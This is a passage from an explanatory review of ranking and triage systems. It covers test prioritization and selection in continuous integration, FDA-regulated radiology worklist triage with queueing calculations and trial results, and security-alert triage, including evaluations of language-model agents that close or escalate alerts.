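The learned ranker did clearly better in three of the five comparisons. On Teamscale its lead over text matching was not statistically significant, and on the Apache projects the simple rule did slightly better. Reale and colleagues also cite a 2024 study of the same Apache data, in which Cheng and colleagues found that simple rules detected as many faults as learned methods with much less overhead. Simple rules match the models often enough that a team should try them first, but the gaps at BMW and GitLab are large enough to justify using a model.

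Engineers can also improve a simple rule without training anything. Reale and colleagues' method, DANTE, uses past builds to estimate how likely a test is to keep failing after a recent failure. It adds a score for how closely the test's text matches the changed code, multiplies the sum by the number of recent failures, and divides by the test's running time. DANTE had the highest median APFDc in the study, 0.87, but its advantage over the learned ranker was not statistically significant on seven of the nine individual projects.

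### Skipping tests in production

Test selection carries more risk than reordering, and the large companies that use it have published how many failures it catches. *Predictive Test Selection* (Machalica, Samylkin and colleagues, 2018) describes an influential early system at Facebook, in which a model trained on past test results chose which tests to run on each change. The system halved the infrastructure cost of testing while still reporting over 95% of individual test failures and over 99.9% of faulty changes. The second figure is higher because a faulty change often makes several tests fail, and one reported failure is enough to alert the developer.

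The same effect improves the results of random selection. Google's system ranks its *targets*, meaning individual tests and builds, by how likely they are to have just broken. Kondareddy and colleagues evaluated it on three months of data with about 20,000 distinct breakages. Running the top 25% of targets caught 85% of the breakages, while running a random 25% caught 56%. If a breakage affects k targets, a random quarter will include at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.75ᵏ, which is 25% for one target, 58% for three and 94% for ten. The model's lead over random selection is therefore 29 percentage points, much smaller than the 60-point gap between the 85% of breakages caught and the 25% of targets run. The study doesn't compare the model with running recently failed targets first.

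A selection system's performance also depends heavily on how many tests the team lets it run. Plyusnin and colleagues report in their summary that the top 15% of tests at T-Technologies caught 95% of failures in 36 minutes. But the company normally runs at most 50 tests per change, or 0.8% of the suite. At that setting, a run takes about 7 minutes and catches 26% of failures, about 30 times what random selection would catch, and leaves the rest for later.

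The comparison with the company's previous system is weak evidence of the model's quality, because that system did worse than random selection would on average. It used hand-written rules and records of which code each test executes, and it caught 21% of the failures by selecting 43% of the tests. A random 43% of the tests would catch 43% of the failures on average.

### Flaky tests

A *flaky* test passes on one run and fails on another although the code hasn't changed. The cause may be timing, an outside service that doesn't respond, or a random number. Such a test is not a deterministic verifier, and no ranking can make its verdicts reliable. Even if each of 1,000 tests fails at random only once in 1,000 runs, about 63% of full runs will contain at least one false failure.

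False failures can outnumber real ones. Jungwirth and colleagues cite findings that flaky tests cause up to 84% of changes from pass to fail at Google and 99% in the Chrome browser project. They also analyzed 1,065 failures over 50 months in JabRef, an open-source reference manager, and found that more than 90% were flaky.

Identifying flaky tests takes many reruns. SAP ran a subset of its HANA tests 100 times on the same build, and researchers labeled a test flaky if it neither passed every time nor failed every time. This method still misses some flaky tests, because a test that fails in 1% of runs has a 37% chance of passing all 100.

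Rerunning a test immediately can repeat the same false result. At Google, a faulty compiler step sometimes produces a bad file without reporting an error, and the build system stores the file for reuse. Every rerun then fails until the stored copy expires or the build moves to another data center. Kondareddy and colleagues wait a week before labeling their training data so that later runs can expose these false failures.

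A model trained on unfiltered test results learns to rank flaky tests near the top because they have failed often. If researchers then count flaky failures as correct predictions when they evaluate the ranking, the model gets credit for predicting noise. Simple rules based on past failures have the same weakness. When Reale and colleagues counted only failures from tests that were not flaky, DANTE's lead over the rule that runs recently failed tests first became much larger. They attribute this to DANTE's tendency to favor tests whose failures persist from one build to the next.

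Jungwirth and colleagues randomly flipped between 10% and 50% of the training labels to measure the effect of bad labels. The model trained on past failures got significantly worse at every level. They also tested a model that doesn't use test results and instead learns which tests developers edit together with which code. With clean data, this model scored somewhat lower than the failure-trained one, at 0.91 for BMW, 0.88 for Teamscale and 0.86 for GitLab. With more than 10% of labels flipped for both models, it scored higher on BMW and Teamscale, by between 0.07 and 0.27. Random flips only roughly imitate real flakiness, which affects some tests far more than others.

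T-Technologies removes tests with an unstable record before each run. This reduces false alarms for developers, but a removed test can't catch a real fault. The company also reruns failing tests several times to confirm the result. The new model picked more failing tests than the old system did, so it triggered more reruns. Together with compilation delays, the reruns at first made the whole process slower, even though it ran fewer tests.

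### Tests without a history

A rule that runs recently failed tests first gives no basis for ranking a test that has never failed. In the data of Jungwirth and colleagues, 39% of failing tests had no recorded earlier failure. DANTE's published formula has the same problem because it multiplies by the number of recent failures, so a test without any scores zero, however closely it matches the changed code.

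Information about a code change can help a model rank tests for a project it wasn't trained on. In *Commit-Aware Learning-Based Test Case Prioritization for Continuous Integration*, Abbondante and Canfora (2026) trained models on some Java projects and tested them on others. They measured accuracy by F1, which combines the share of predicted failures that are real with the share of real failures predicted. On four projects, gradient boosting had a median F1 between 0.88 and 0.94 when it used features such as the number of changed lines, and below 0.04 when it didn't. The gain could be much smaller in daily use, because the projects come from a collection of known faulty versions, while most ordinary changes break nothing.

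The model that Jungwirth and colleagues trained on joint edits can also rank tests that have never failed, and it needs no archive of test results. A model trained on test failures needed five weeks of filtered results to match it on BMW and Teamscale, and one week on GitLab. But the joint-edit model has little data on tests that developers seldom edit. BMW's acceptance tests, which check safety and other requirements, are mostly written once and left alone, and the model did worse when the researchers included them. In two BMW changes, it ranked the failing test worse than chance. That test covered much of the codebase, and nobody had edited it during the study.

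An easier remedy for new and edited tests is to run them regardless of score. Jungwirth and colleagues suggest this for edited tests after finding two Teamscale changes in which the edit to the test caused the failure.

### The full run as a backstop

Companies that skip tests generally still run the whole suite on a schedule. Facebook did so every few hours, and T-Technologies does it every night. Google runs all affected tests as often as capacity allows, and runs a smaller selection about every 20 minutes in between. Jungwirth and colleagues suggest running selected tests during the week and all tests at the weekend.

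With this backstop, skipping a test only delays the discovery of a fault, provided that some test can detect the fault. The length of the delay depends on the schedule. At T-Technologies, the 74% of failures that the 50 selected tests miss are not found until night. Under a weekend schedule, a fault merged on Monday could go unnoticed for five days while other developers build on the faulty code.

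Google already does full test runs frequently, but Kondareddy and colleagues calculated from observed running times that adding the selected runs would cut the median time to detect a breakage from 107 minutes to 37. Breakages that the selected runs miss would still go undetected until the full run.

Finding a failure late also makes it harder to identify the change that caused it. If a nightly run covers 100 changes and a test fails, any of them could be responsible. The team can run a binary search over the day's versions and find the responsible change in at most seven reruns. A single flaky result can lead this search to the wrong change, so Google's version accounts for each test's history of flakiness. Google automatically undoes a change only if it breaks at least 10 targets, because findings based on fewer are less reliable.

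A full test run protects users only if it finishes before the software is released. Google's release systems use the full run's results to decide whether to go ahead, while the selected runs mainly warn developers sooner. A company that released software after a selected run alone would be treating the skipped tests as passed.

Full runs also produce results for tests the model would have skipped. T-Technologies trains its model on the nightly results, so the model doesn't learn only from tests it selected. But those results cover a whole day's changes at once, and the model has to make predictions for one change at a time.

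## Reordering a queue that people read in full

Radiologists report on every scan, whatever score a model gives it, so software that only prioritizes scans can change how long each patient waits but not whether the scan is read. How much prioritizing helps depends on the length of the queue and on what happens to the patient after the report.

### Software that may only prioritize

*Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, a simulation study from 2020, notes that many hospitals still read scans in the order they arrive. Doctors can label a request as urgent, but the labels are often vague or missing, so a scan showing a brain bleed can wait behind routine ones.

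In September 2017, Viz.ai asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to classify ContaCT, its software for spotting possible strokes. The agency did so in February 2018, and its *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) added the new device class to federal regulations as 21 CFR 892.2080. By late 2025, the FDA had cleared more than 87 triage products.

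Software in this class may analyze scans and notify a chosen list of clinicians when a time-sensitive one is ready. It must leave every case in the queue, and it may not mark any part of the image or direct the reader to a location in it. Under the FDA's product definition, the software gives no information from its analysis other than the triage and notification, so a radiologist learns that it flagged a scan but not where the problem might be. Ordinary care continues in parallel and remains the default for all cases. Products that help detect or diagnose disease belong to other device classes.

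Manufacturers must show that their software provides effective triage, for example by shortening the time until a clinician reviews a flagged scan. The FDA also lists three risks: the software may fail to flag a scan with a serious finding, a flag for one patient may delay the review of other patients' scans, and clinicians may treat a flag as a diagnosis.

In October 2025 Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA for an exemption from premarket review. The FDA's *Medical Devices; Exemption from Premarket Notification* (2025) explains that the exemption would have let a manufacturer with one cleared triage product sell others without a new review, if it monitored them after sale and met other conditions. The FDA denied the petition in April 2026. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* reports that the agency's reasons included variable performance, the risk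 of false results and the limits of monitoring products after sale.

### Mean waits in a queue with two priorities

Suppose one radiologist takes 10 minutes per scan on average and is busy 90% of the time, and the software flags 10% of scans. The radiologist reads flagged scans first but always finishes the current scan before starting another, which queueing theorists call *non-preemptive* priority. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) gives general formulas for the mean waits. They simplify if scans arrive at random and reading times follow an exponential distribution with the same average for every scan.

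Let S be the average reading time (here 10 minutes), ρ the share of time the radiologist is busy (0.9), and ρ_F the share of time spent on flagged scans (0.09).

A new scan first waits for the radiologist to finish the scan in hand. There is one in hand with probability ρ, and an exponential reading time has S minutes left on average however long it has already lasted. This part of the wait therefore averages ρS, or 9 minutes. A flagged scan also waits for the flagged scans ahead of it, which take ρ_F × W_F minutes on average, where W_F is the mean wait of a flagged scan. So W_F = ρS + ρ_F × W_F, which gives

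W_F = ρS / (1 − ρ_F) = 9 / 0.91 ≈ 9.9 minutes.

An unflagged scan waits for everything ahead of it and also for any flagged scan that arrives in the meantime. Its mean wait is

W_U = ρS / ((1 − ρ_F)(1 − ρ)) = 9 / (0.91 × 0.1) ≈ 98.9 minutes.

Without the software, when the radiologist reads scans in order of arrival, the mean wait is

W = ρS / (1 − ρ) = 9 / 0.1 = 90 minutes.

The average wait over all patients is 90 minutes with or without the software, since 0.1 × 9.9 + 0.9 × 98.9 = 90. Reordering doesn't free up any reading time. One patient in ten waits about 80 minutes less, and the other nine each wait about 9 minutes longer.

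Some radiologists interrupt an unflagged scan as soon as a flagged one arrives. Flagged scans then wait about 1 minute and unflagged ones about 100, including interruptions. Mastrianni and colleagues list the two-class formulas for this case under the non-preemptive heading. This appears to be a mistake, because the formulas assume that flagged scans never wait for an unflagged one to finish.

### What a missed case loses

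A sick patient whose scan the software fails to flag waits 98.9 minutes on average. That is 89 minutes longer than if the software had flagged the scan, but only 9 minutes longer than if the hospital had no software.

Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, combine the two waits into an average for all sick patients:

W_D = sensitivity × W_F + (1 − sensitivity) × W_U,

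where sensitivity is the share of sick patients whose scans the software flags. At a sensitivity of 90%, the average is 0.9 × 9.9 + 0.1 × 98.9, or about 19 minutes instead of 90. The software would have to be very bad to make sick patients worse off on average. In this model they break even when the sensitivity equals the share of all scans flagged, here 10%, which is what flagging scans at random would achieve.

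False alarms lengthen the wait for patients the software misses. If it flags half of all scans instead of a tenth, flagged scans wait about 16 minutes and unflagged ones about 164, so a missed patient waits 74 minutes longer than without the software. Samuelson, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of CADt Devices Using Queueing Theory*, likewise found in simulations that triage works best when it prioritizes a small share of the scans in a busy clinic.

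The gain shrinks quickly when radiologists are less busy, because few scans are waiting. The following table shows waits in minutes, using the same formulas with 10 minutes per scan and 10% of scans flagged.

| Share of time the radiologist is busy | Order of arrival | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 5.3 | 10.5 |
| 80% | 40 | 8.7 | 43.5 |
| 90% | 90 | 9.9 | 98.9 |
| 95% | 190 | 10.5 | 209.9 |

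The radiologist reads a flagged scan about 80 minutes sooner when busy 90% of the time, and less than 5 minutes sooner when busy 50% of the time. A missed case also has a shorter added wait in a quiet department, about half a minute at 50%. Flagging saves less time with two radiologists than with one.

Thompson, Levine and colleagues write that reordering the queue saves sick patients about an hour when one radiologist is busy 80% of the time, but their summary plot shows a saving of about 36 minutes for almost the same settings. The plot must be right, because the whole wait is only 40 minutes when cases are read in order of arrival.

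### Urgent patients the software doesn't look for

Most triage products look for a single condition, so scans of patients with other emergencies wait with the other unflagged scans. Mastrianni and colleagues modeled a radiologist who takes 30 minutes per scan and is busy 80% of the time. In their model, the software flags suspected blockages of a large brain artery but not bleeding around the brain, which shows up on a different type of CT scan. With the paper's settings, the formulas above give an average wait that is about 87 minutes shorter for patients with a blocked artery and about 6 minutes longer for patients with bleeding.

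The balance gets worse if the manufacturer makes the software more sensitive but also more prone to false alarms. In the simulations, the time saved for patients with a blocked artery peaked when the software wrongly flagged about 20% of the blockage-free scans it analyzed. Beyond that point, the time saved fell, and the delay for patients with bleeding grew to about 50 minutes.

A hospital with several products can read all flagged scans in order of arrival or rank the flagged conditions by urgency. Ranking generally saves more time for patients with the most urgent condition but further delays those with less urgent ones. In May 2026 the FDA published the simulation software, so manufacturers and hospitals can estimate these tradeoffs with their own numbers.

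### The model's predictions in a real hospital

Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, compared the queueing model with records from an academic medical center that had introduced software to flag possible pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. They measured the time from the end of the scan to the first report for patients who had a clot, using 4,694 scans from before the change and 6,558 from after it.

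During working hours, the mean time fell from 68.9 minutes to 46.7, a saving of 22.2 minutes (95% confidence interval 5.9 to 38.6). On nights, weekends and holidays, it fell from 44.8 minutes to 42.0, which was not a statistically significant change. The model's predicted savings were 29.6 minutes during working hours and 2.1 minutes at other times. A new scan arrived every 2.2 minutes on average during working hours and every 3.2 minutes at other times, so the software helped when the department was busier.

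This is decent support for the theory, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out the effects of other changes at the hospital between 2018 and 2022. The researchers also had to drop 5,327 of the original 16,579 scans, because staff had entered scan times by hand and some of those times were later than the report.

Earlier studies of the same condition had mixed results. Among those that Thompson, Fergus and colleagues list, one found a significant saving of 12 minutes and another found a saving of 7 minutes that could easily be due to chance. The largest effect was for clots found on scans ordered for another reason. In one hospital, the median time to report such scans fell from 7,772 minutes, more than five days, to 148 minutes. A scan that nobody considers urgent can wait for days, so moving it to the front of the queue can save days. However, a second study of these incidental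 findings found no significant change.

### LungIMPACT

All these studies measure the time until a report, but patients care about diagnosis and treatment. The LungIMPACT trial measured both. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 93,326 chest X-rays that primary care staff requested at five hospital trusts in England's National Health Service (NHS) between July 2023 and December 2024.

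The trial's design separates the effect of reordering the queue from the other effects of AI. The researchers randomly chose the weekdays on which each site would use prioritization. In both arms, the software, qXR from Qure.ai, analyzed every X-ray, and the person writing the report could see its marks on the image. On days with prioritization, the software also sent a notification to the worklist for each X-ray it classified as abnormal, so that staff could report it immediately. There were 45,987 X-rays on days with prioritization and 47,339 on days without it.

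Reports came sooner, but nothing after them did. The table gives medians.

| Time from chest X-ray to | Without prioritization | With prioritization |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 47.0 hours | 34.1 hours |
| CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| Urgent cancer referral | 15 days | 14 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| Start of cancer treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Only the difference in time to report was statistically significant. The stage of cancer at diagnosis didn't differ significantly either.

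Many of the CT scans were unrelated to the X-ray, which explains why the median time to CT was longer than the time to diagnosis. When the researchers counted only CT scans within 14 days, the median was 8 days in both arms.

The trial gives stronger evidence about time to CT than about time to diagnosis. The 95% confidence interval for time to CT runs from 7% shorter to 2% longer, which makes a useful effect unlikely. For time to diagnosis, which rests on 558 people with lung cancer, the interval runs from 17% shorter to 16% longer. The researchers designed the trial to detect a gain of 10 days, so it could have missed a gain of two or three days.

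### Why faster reports didn't bring faster diagnosis

The 13 hours saved on the median report are about 1% of the 46 days to diagnosis. Flagged X-rays may have gained more, since the medians cover flagged and unflagged ones together. But even if every report had been ready immediately after the X-ray, the saving would have been about two days unless a later step had also changed.

Prioritization barely changed how soon patients had CT scans. NHS guidance says that a patient with a suspicious chest X-ray should have a CT scan within 72 hours, preferably on the same day. With prioritization, 88 CT scans took place on the same day and 241 within 72 hours, compared with 84 and 236 without it. Woznitza and colleagues suggest that the hospitals lacked the capacity to report immediately and to arrange the next tests. If so, a report that arrives half a day earlier only lets the patient start waiting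 for the next test half a day earlier.

An earlier study by members of the same team supports this explanation. Radiographers reported X-rays immediately and sent patients with suspicious findings straight to a same-day CT scan. The median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. The study was small, with 49 cancers, but it changed both when X-rays were reported and what happened next.

Stroke care also shows that time saved early can carry through to treatment when a team is ready to act. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, a 2026 review, cites a study in which hospitals using AI to detect blocked brain arteries notified the treatment team 22 minutes sooner after the scan. The time from the patient's arrival to the start of the procedure to remove the clot fell by 23 minutes, so apparently none of the early gain was lost. Thompson, Levine and colleagues cite an analysis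 in which treating stroke patients 15 minutes sooner left 3.9% of them with less disability.

Woznitza and colleagues conclude that hospitals in this setting shouldn't include worklist prioritization when they introduce AI for chest X-rays. That seems right for a hospital where patients wait a week for a CT scan. A hospital that could offer the scan the same afternoon would have more reason to try prioritization, though having people report the X-rays immediately might work as well.

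### The order and the verdict in LungIMPACT

Time to diagnosis varied much more with the reader's verdict than with the order of the queue, and moving an X-ray to the front is of little use if the reader then sees nothing wrong with it. The AI rated the X-ray abnormal in 503 of the 558 people with lung cancer. When the reader also reported an abnormality, the median time to diagnosis was 38 days. The reader reported 53 of the 503 X-rays as normal, and the median for those was 106 days.

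The researchers made this comparison after the trial, and it doesn't prove that the human reports caused the delays. Subtle cancers are harder to see and probably slower to diagnose anyway. The abnormality the AI marked also may not have been the cancer. Woznitza and colleagues know of only a few cases in which the reader definitely made an error.

Human readers also reported abnormalities in 22 of the 55 people whose X-rays the AI rated normal but who turned out to have cancer. The median time to diagnosis for those 22 was 50 days, not much longer than when both the AI and the human reader had found something abnormal. If the hospitals had closed every X-ray that the AI rated normal without a human reading it, nobody would have reported those abnormalities.

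The AI and the human report disagreed about at least one finding on 28,261 X-rays, or 30%. Experts reviewed 26,505 of them and recommended some action for 4,994. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 6,750, which seems to include 1,756 X-rays that nobody reviewed.

### Reordering compared with notification

Part of the gain may depend on how the software delivers its priorities. Momin and colleagues (2025) systematically reviewed 38 studies of AI triage in radiology. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in this review, systems that reorder the reading list cut the time to report by 43.7%, while systems that only send a notification cut it by 7.6%, a statistically significant difference.

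A plausible reason for the gap is that a radiologist has to notice a notification and decide to leave the current list, whereas a reordered list puts the urgent scan next without extra effort. But the two figures come from different hospitals, and the queueing formulas show that a busy department gains far more than a quiet one from the same software. Some of the gap could therefore be due to where each type of system was used.

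LungIMPACT doesn't fit fully into either group because its software sent a notification, but to the worklist. The median time to report fell by 27%, between the two averages. The trial also shows why a large percentage cut in reporting time is weak evidence of benefit to patients. Time to report can also combine two effects, because some products both reorder the list and help write the report. However, *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* measures the wait and the writing separately.

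### One reader or two

A score can also determine how closely people inspect a scan. In breast cancer screening, two radiologists often read every mammogram. A Swedish randomized trial of about 106,000 women compared this with using AI to help decide whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram.

Gommers and colleagues reported the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, without raising more false alarms. Interim results had shown a 44% cut in the reading workload. If every reading counts equally, that is 1.12 readings per woman instead of 2, so about 88% of the women had one reader and 12% had two.

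In this system, a woman with a low score loses the second reading rather than waiting longer for a result. If her only reader misses a cancer, she gets a normal result, and no later reading will correct it. The relevant check is therefore the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between screenings. These were 12% less common in the AI group. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but it gives no sign that removing most of the second readings led to more missed cancers.

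The radiologists in the trial also used the AI while reading, so we can't tell from the results how much of the higher detection rate came from giving the second readings to the right women.

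## Triage of security alerts

Many security teams never get through their alerts, whereas radiologists eventually read every scan. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), sponsored by a security vendor, cites a 2025 survey of security operations centers (SOCs) in which two-thirds of teams could not keep pace and nearly half of all alerts went uninvestigated. The paper also calculates that if a mid-sized organization gets 4,500 alerts a day and each takes 10 minutes, handling them all would take 750 hours, a full working day for nearly 94 analysts.

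Estimates of how many alerts are false vary widely. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) cites both a rate approaching 99% and industry reports of 40–45%. The 99% figure comes from *99% False Positives*, for which Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners and then studied the views of 21. It therefore reflects analysts' impressions, not measured rates. The practitioners attributed most false alarms to benign triggers, alerts that correctly match a rule but have a legitimate explanation.

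By contrast, Yang and colleagues measured their figure of 0.01%, which is the share of alerts at the American supercomputing center that they connected to successful attacks. The figure rests on only three attacks, which accounted for 1,114 of the center's 14.4 million network alerts between December 2020 and July 2022. One of the three attacks raised 1,101 of those 1,114 alerts.

### One attack and its 1,101 alerts

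In November 2021 an attacker got into one of the center's servers through a misconfigured database. The attacker connected at 3:42 a.m., downloaded three files to the server two minutes later, and then used it to scan other machines and guess passwords.

A *detection rule* describes a suspicious pattern, such as one machine contacting many others, and software raises an alert whenever the pattern occurs. Activity that matches no rule never reaches the later stages, but rules do not order or remove alerts. Nearly all of the 1,101 alerts concerned what the attacker did after getting in, and 1,069 of them were for repeated login attempts from the compromised server.

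A *filter* removes alerts before an analyst sees them. The supercomputing center's filter automatically blocks the senders of well-known attack patterns. It handled 44.9% of the alerts and left about 13,764 a day for people. Other organizations use a learned model as the filter. The model's output is then the verdict on the alerts it suppresses, because nobody reviews them.

A *ranker* orders the remaining alerts and removes none. Of the center's 17,839 alerts on the day of the attack, 1,101 came from the attack, 4,028 came from failed attacks, 7,093 had a known legitimate explanation, and 5,617 had other or unknown causes. A useful ranker would put one of the 1,101 near the top, but not all of them, because analysts would then read the same finding more than a thousand times.

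*Grouping* solves this by combining alerts that share a machine, an account or a period into one *incident*. Some systems, including Microsoft's, group alerts first and then rank the incidents. Grouping can hide an alert without removing it. If software attaches an attack's only alert to a harmless incident, an analyst may close both together. Grouping can also lose details. When one attacker scans 200 machines, the center's monitoring tool records a single alert without listing the machines. Yang and colleagues had to recover the targets from the connection logs, which the center keeps for only two years.

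The analyst then gives the verdict. In many SOCs, a junior analyst either closes an alert or escalates it to a more experienced colleague. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* that a closed alert may never get another look. In the November attack, the analysts confirmed the malicious download and cut off the server.

Of the other two attacks in the same period, one raised 12 alerts and the other raised one. A model that recognized only the November attack would find 98.8% of the attack alerts but only one of the three attacks. Most studies of triage count alerts, so they can report high recall for a model that misses a whole attack.

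### How the scorers work

Many filters and rankers learn from old alerts, each labeled with an analyst's decision to escalate or dismiss it. Their inputs include the alert's type, source and severity, how often similar alerts have arrived recently, and how important the affected machine is. Ndichu and colleagues report that the usual choices are random forests and gradient boosting, which are also common in test ranking. Deep neural networks have had little advantage over them unless the data form a sequence or a network.

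A model trained this way also learns the analysts' mistakes. If tired analysts routinely dismissed one kind of alert, the model learns to rank that kind low, and even fewer people look at it. The model also learns patterns that are of no use at other companies. For example, one company's records may show that a certain machine is always harmless because it runs the company's own security scans.

A *risk score* combines evidence about an alert with information about the machine and the user. One version, risk-based alerting, adds up points for each user or machine. Suppose a company gives 20 points for a login from a new country, 40 for a new administrator account and 50 for an unusually large upload, and notifies an analyst when one user's total passes 100. No single one of these events would trigger a notification, but all three together score 110.

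The threshold makes this system a filter as well as a scorer, since a user who stays at 90 points never appears in the queue. Vendors report large cuts in alert volume, but Ndichu and colleagues found little peer-reviewed evaluation of commercial versions. The scores also depend on good records, because an organization without a reliable list of its machines can't supply the model with information about which ones matter most.

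With *deferral*, the model passes uncertain cases to an analyst. For example, it might close an alert if it estimates the chance of an attack at below 0.1%, escalate it if the chance is above 50%, and defer everything in between. The model's output is still the verdict on the alerts it closes, so its average accuracy matters less than how often those alerts are real attacks.

Ndichu and colleagues describe a 2025 system, L2DHF, that uses analysts' feedback to learn when to defer alerts. It deferred 37% fewer alerts in tests on public datasets. The tests used simulated feedback and a nonstandard measure of accuracy, so they are weak evidence of what a working team would gain.

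### DeepCASE and AACT

An older approach reduces the number of decisions analysts have to make. DeepCASE (van Ede et al., 2022) is based on the idea that the meaning of a security event depends on what happened before it. A neural network learns which preceding events matter for the current one. The software then groups sequences in which similar earlier events mattered. Analysts label each group, and the label applies to every sequence in it.

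According to Ndichu and colleagues, DeepCASE reduced analysts' workload by 90.53% in an evaluation on real company data and synthetic data. It underestimated the risk in fewer than 0.001% of cases. If that is a share of all events, the errors could still amount to a tenth of the attack events in a stream where 0.01% of events come from successful attacks.

Analysts label groups of sequences in DeepCASE, but they don't inspect every sequence in a group. If an analyst examines 10 sequences in a group of 1,000 and calls the group harmless, the other 990 get that verdict because the model put them in the group. DeepCASE also has few labeled groups to rely on when it is new.

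AACT (Turcotte et al., 2025) imitates analysts' actions on individual alerts. Wei and colleagues write that it closes alerts it predicts to be benign and escalates those it predicts to be critical, so it gives verdicts as well as setting priorities. They count it among the systems reported to reduce workload meaningfully with low rates of missed attacks. AACT has also run in a real security operations center, unlike most comparable systems.

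Analysts' decisions are convenient labels for training a system to imitate them, but evaluating the system against those decisions doesn't expose the analysts' own mistakes. If researchers make only this comparison, an attack that both the system and the analysts dismissed counts as a correct closure. A low miss rate measured this way shows that the system rarely does worse than the analysts, which may be good enough for routine alerts. Someone has to investigate further to find attacks that both would miss.

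### Language models that close alerts

Researchers have also given the junior analyst's whole task to language models. Tsegai and colleagues built ALERT-BENCH, a test that replays four days of recorded network activity through a monitoring system. The model gets one alert, searches the logs for context, then escalates or dismisses the alert. The main test has 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from an attack.

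Tsegai and colleagues used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, in five common ways, from one quick pass to repeated checks of its own work. The quick pass dismissed the fewest attack alerts, 40.4%, and the worst approach dismissed 70.2%. The model was 18 months old when the study appeared, so newer models may do better.

A common mistake was to treat a search that found nothing as evidence that nothing had happened. One approach dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, and 30.3% when at least one search returned something. In another approach, self-review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong. Most approaches also had less evidence when they dismissed an alert than when they escalated one, although a dismissal ends the investigation.

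Tsegai and colleagues then designed AIDA, a system that needs stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. One copy of the model investigates and proposes a decision, a second challenges it, and a third either decides or asks for more evidence. Using GPT-4.1 again, AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

The debate between the copies probably did little to reduce misses. On a smaller set with 54 attack alerts, the investigating copy alone caught 50, as many as the full system, while processing less than a fifth as much text. Adding the other two copies cut the false alarms from five to one.

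It is also hard to tell from AIDA's 3.1% and the other approaches' much higher rates how many attacks each would miss, because all 225 attack alerts belong to one campaign and 220 of them come from noisy website scans. Even the worst approach escalated 67 alerts from the campaign, so an analyst would have learned of it with any of them. The quieter steps are a harder test, and AIDA missed all three alerts about scans for open services and one of the two about the attacker gaining administrator rights. However, these five alerts are too few to give a reliable rate.

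Attacks make up 18% of the alerts in the benchmark, far more than in the field. AIDA wrongly escalated 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, or 1.2%. If that rate held for the 13,764 alerts a day that reached people at the supercomputing center, AIDA would send analysts about 160 false alarms a day. At 10 to 20 minutes each, those would take 27 to 54 of the 72 hours that the center's nine analysts work each day between them. No team could read all 13,764 alerts, but this one could just about finish the shorter queue, though it would have to let the model close the rest.

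*REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) tested automatic closing on four kinds of alert from a large company's SOC. For each kind, a language model writes triage instructions based on 100 past alerts and revises them repeatedly within a fixed computing budget. The system adopts the most accurate version that escalated every threat among those 100. If no version did, all alerts go to people. Chen and colleagues then tested the instructions on 150 later alerts.

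The following table shows how many alerts each system closed and how many threats were among them. For REFINE, the share of alerts closed is calculated from the reported accuracy and recall, which are averages over three runs.

| System and test | Threat alerts in the test | Share of all alerts closed | Share of threat alerts closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of three GPT-4.1 investigations, ALERT-BENCH | 225 | 91.5% | 54.2% |
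| AIDA, ALERT-BENCH | 225 | 81.6% | 3.1% |
| REFINE, phishing | 66 | 19% | 0% |
| REFINE, suspicious processes | 60 | 53% | 19.3% |
| REFINE, credential theft | 19 | 41% | 0% |
| REFINE, command and control | 5 | 95% | 0% |

The best-looking result, in the last row, is based on only five threats. A system that missed 45% of threats would still catch all five about one time in 20. The phishing result is better evidence, but REFINE closed only a fifth of those alerts. For suspicious processes, the instructions caught every threat among the earlier alerts but missed about one in five among the later ones. That miss rate is nearly ten times the 2% that Ndichu and colleagues give as the usual limit for filters in production.

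Wei and colleagues built CORTEX, which divides the work among several language model agents. One chooses which kinds of investigation an alert needs, others gather evidence from company systems, and another combines the findings. If any investigation finds cause for concern, the alert goes to an analyst. In tests on investigations from real security operations centers, CORTEX scored an F1 of 0.78 on alerts that needed action, compared with 0.66 for a single model with the same tools. CORTEX took about two and a half minutes per alert, while the single model took 45 seconds.

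F1 combines missed threats with false alarms, so it doesn't measure how many threats CORTEX dismissed. Wei and colleagues also report that the "false-positive rate" fell from 24.9% to 14.2%, but they define this rate over the alerts that the system judged to need no action, where an error is a missed threat, not a false alarm. By that definition, about one in seven dismissals would have been wrong. The definition may be a mistake, but the difference between missed threats and false alarms matters a lot to an organization that wants to close alerts automatically.

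### Language models that set priorities

A model that only sets priorities can do less damage than one that dismisses alerts, because every alert stays in the queue. But in *Possibilities and limitations of using large language models (LLMs) for alert classification*, Rieger, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that setting priorities was harder for language models than judging whether an alert was real. They gave eight models 178 alerts from a laboratory network and asked whether each was real and whether its priority was low, medium, high or critical.

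OpenAI's GPT-4o recognized 94% of the real alerts but also labeled more than 70% of the false ones as real. It did worse on priorities. Of the 30 alerts with high or critical priority, it put 21 in those two classes, along with 57 others that didn't belong there. GPT-4.1 missed 16 of the 30.

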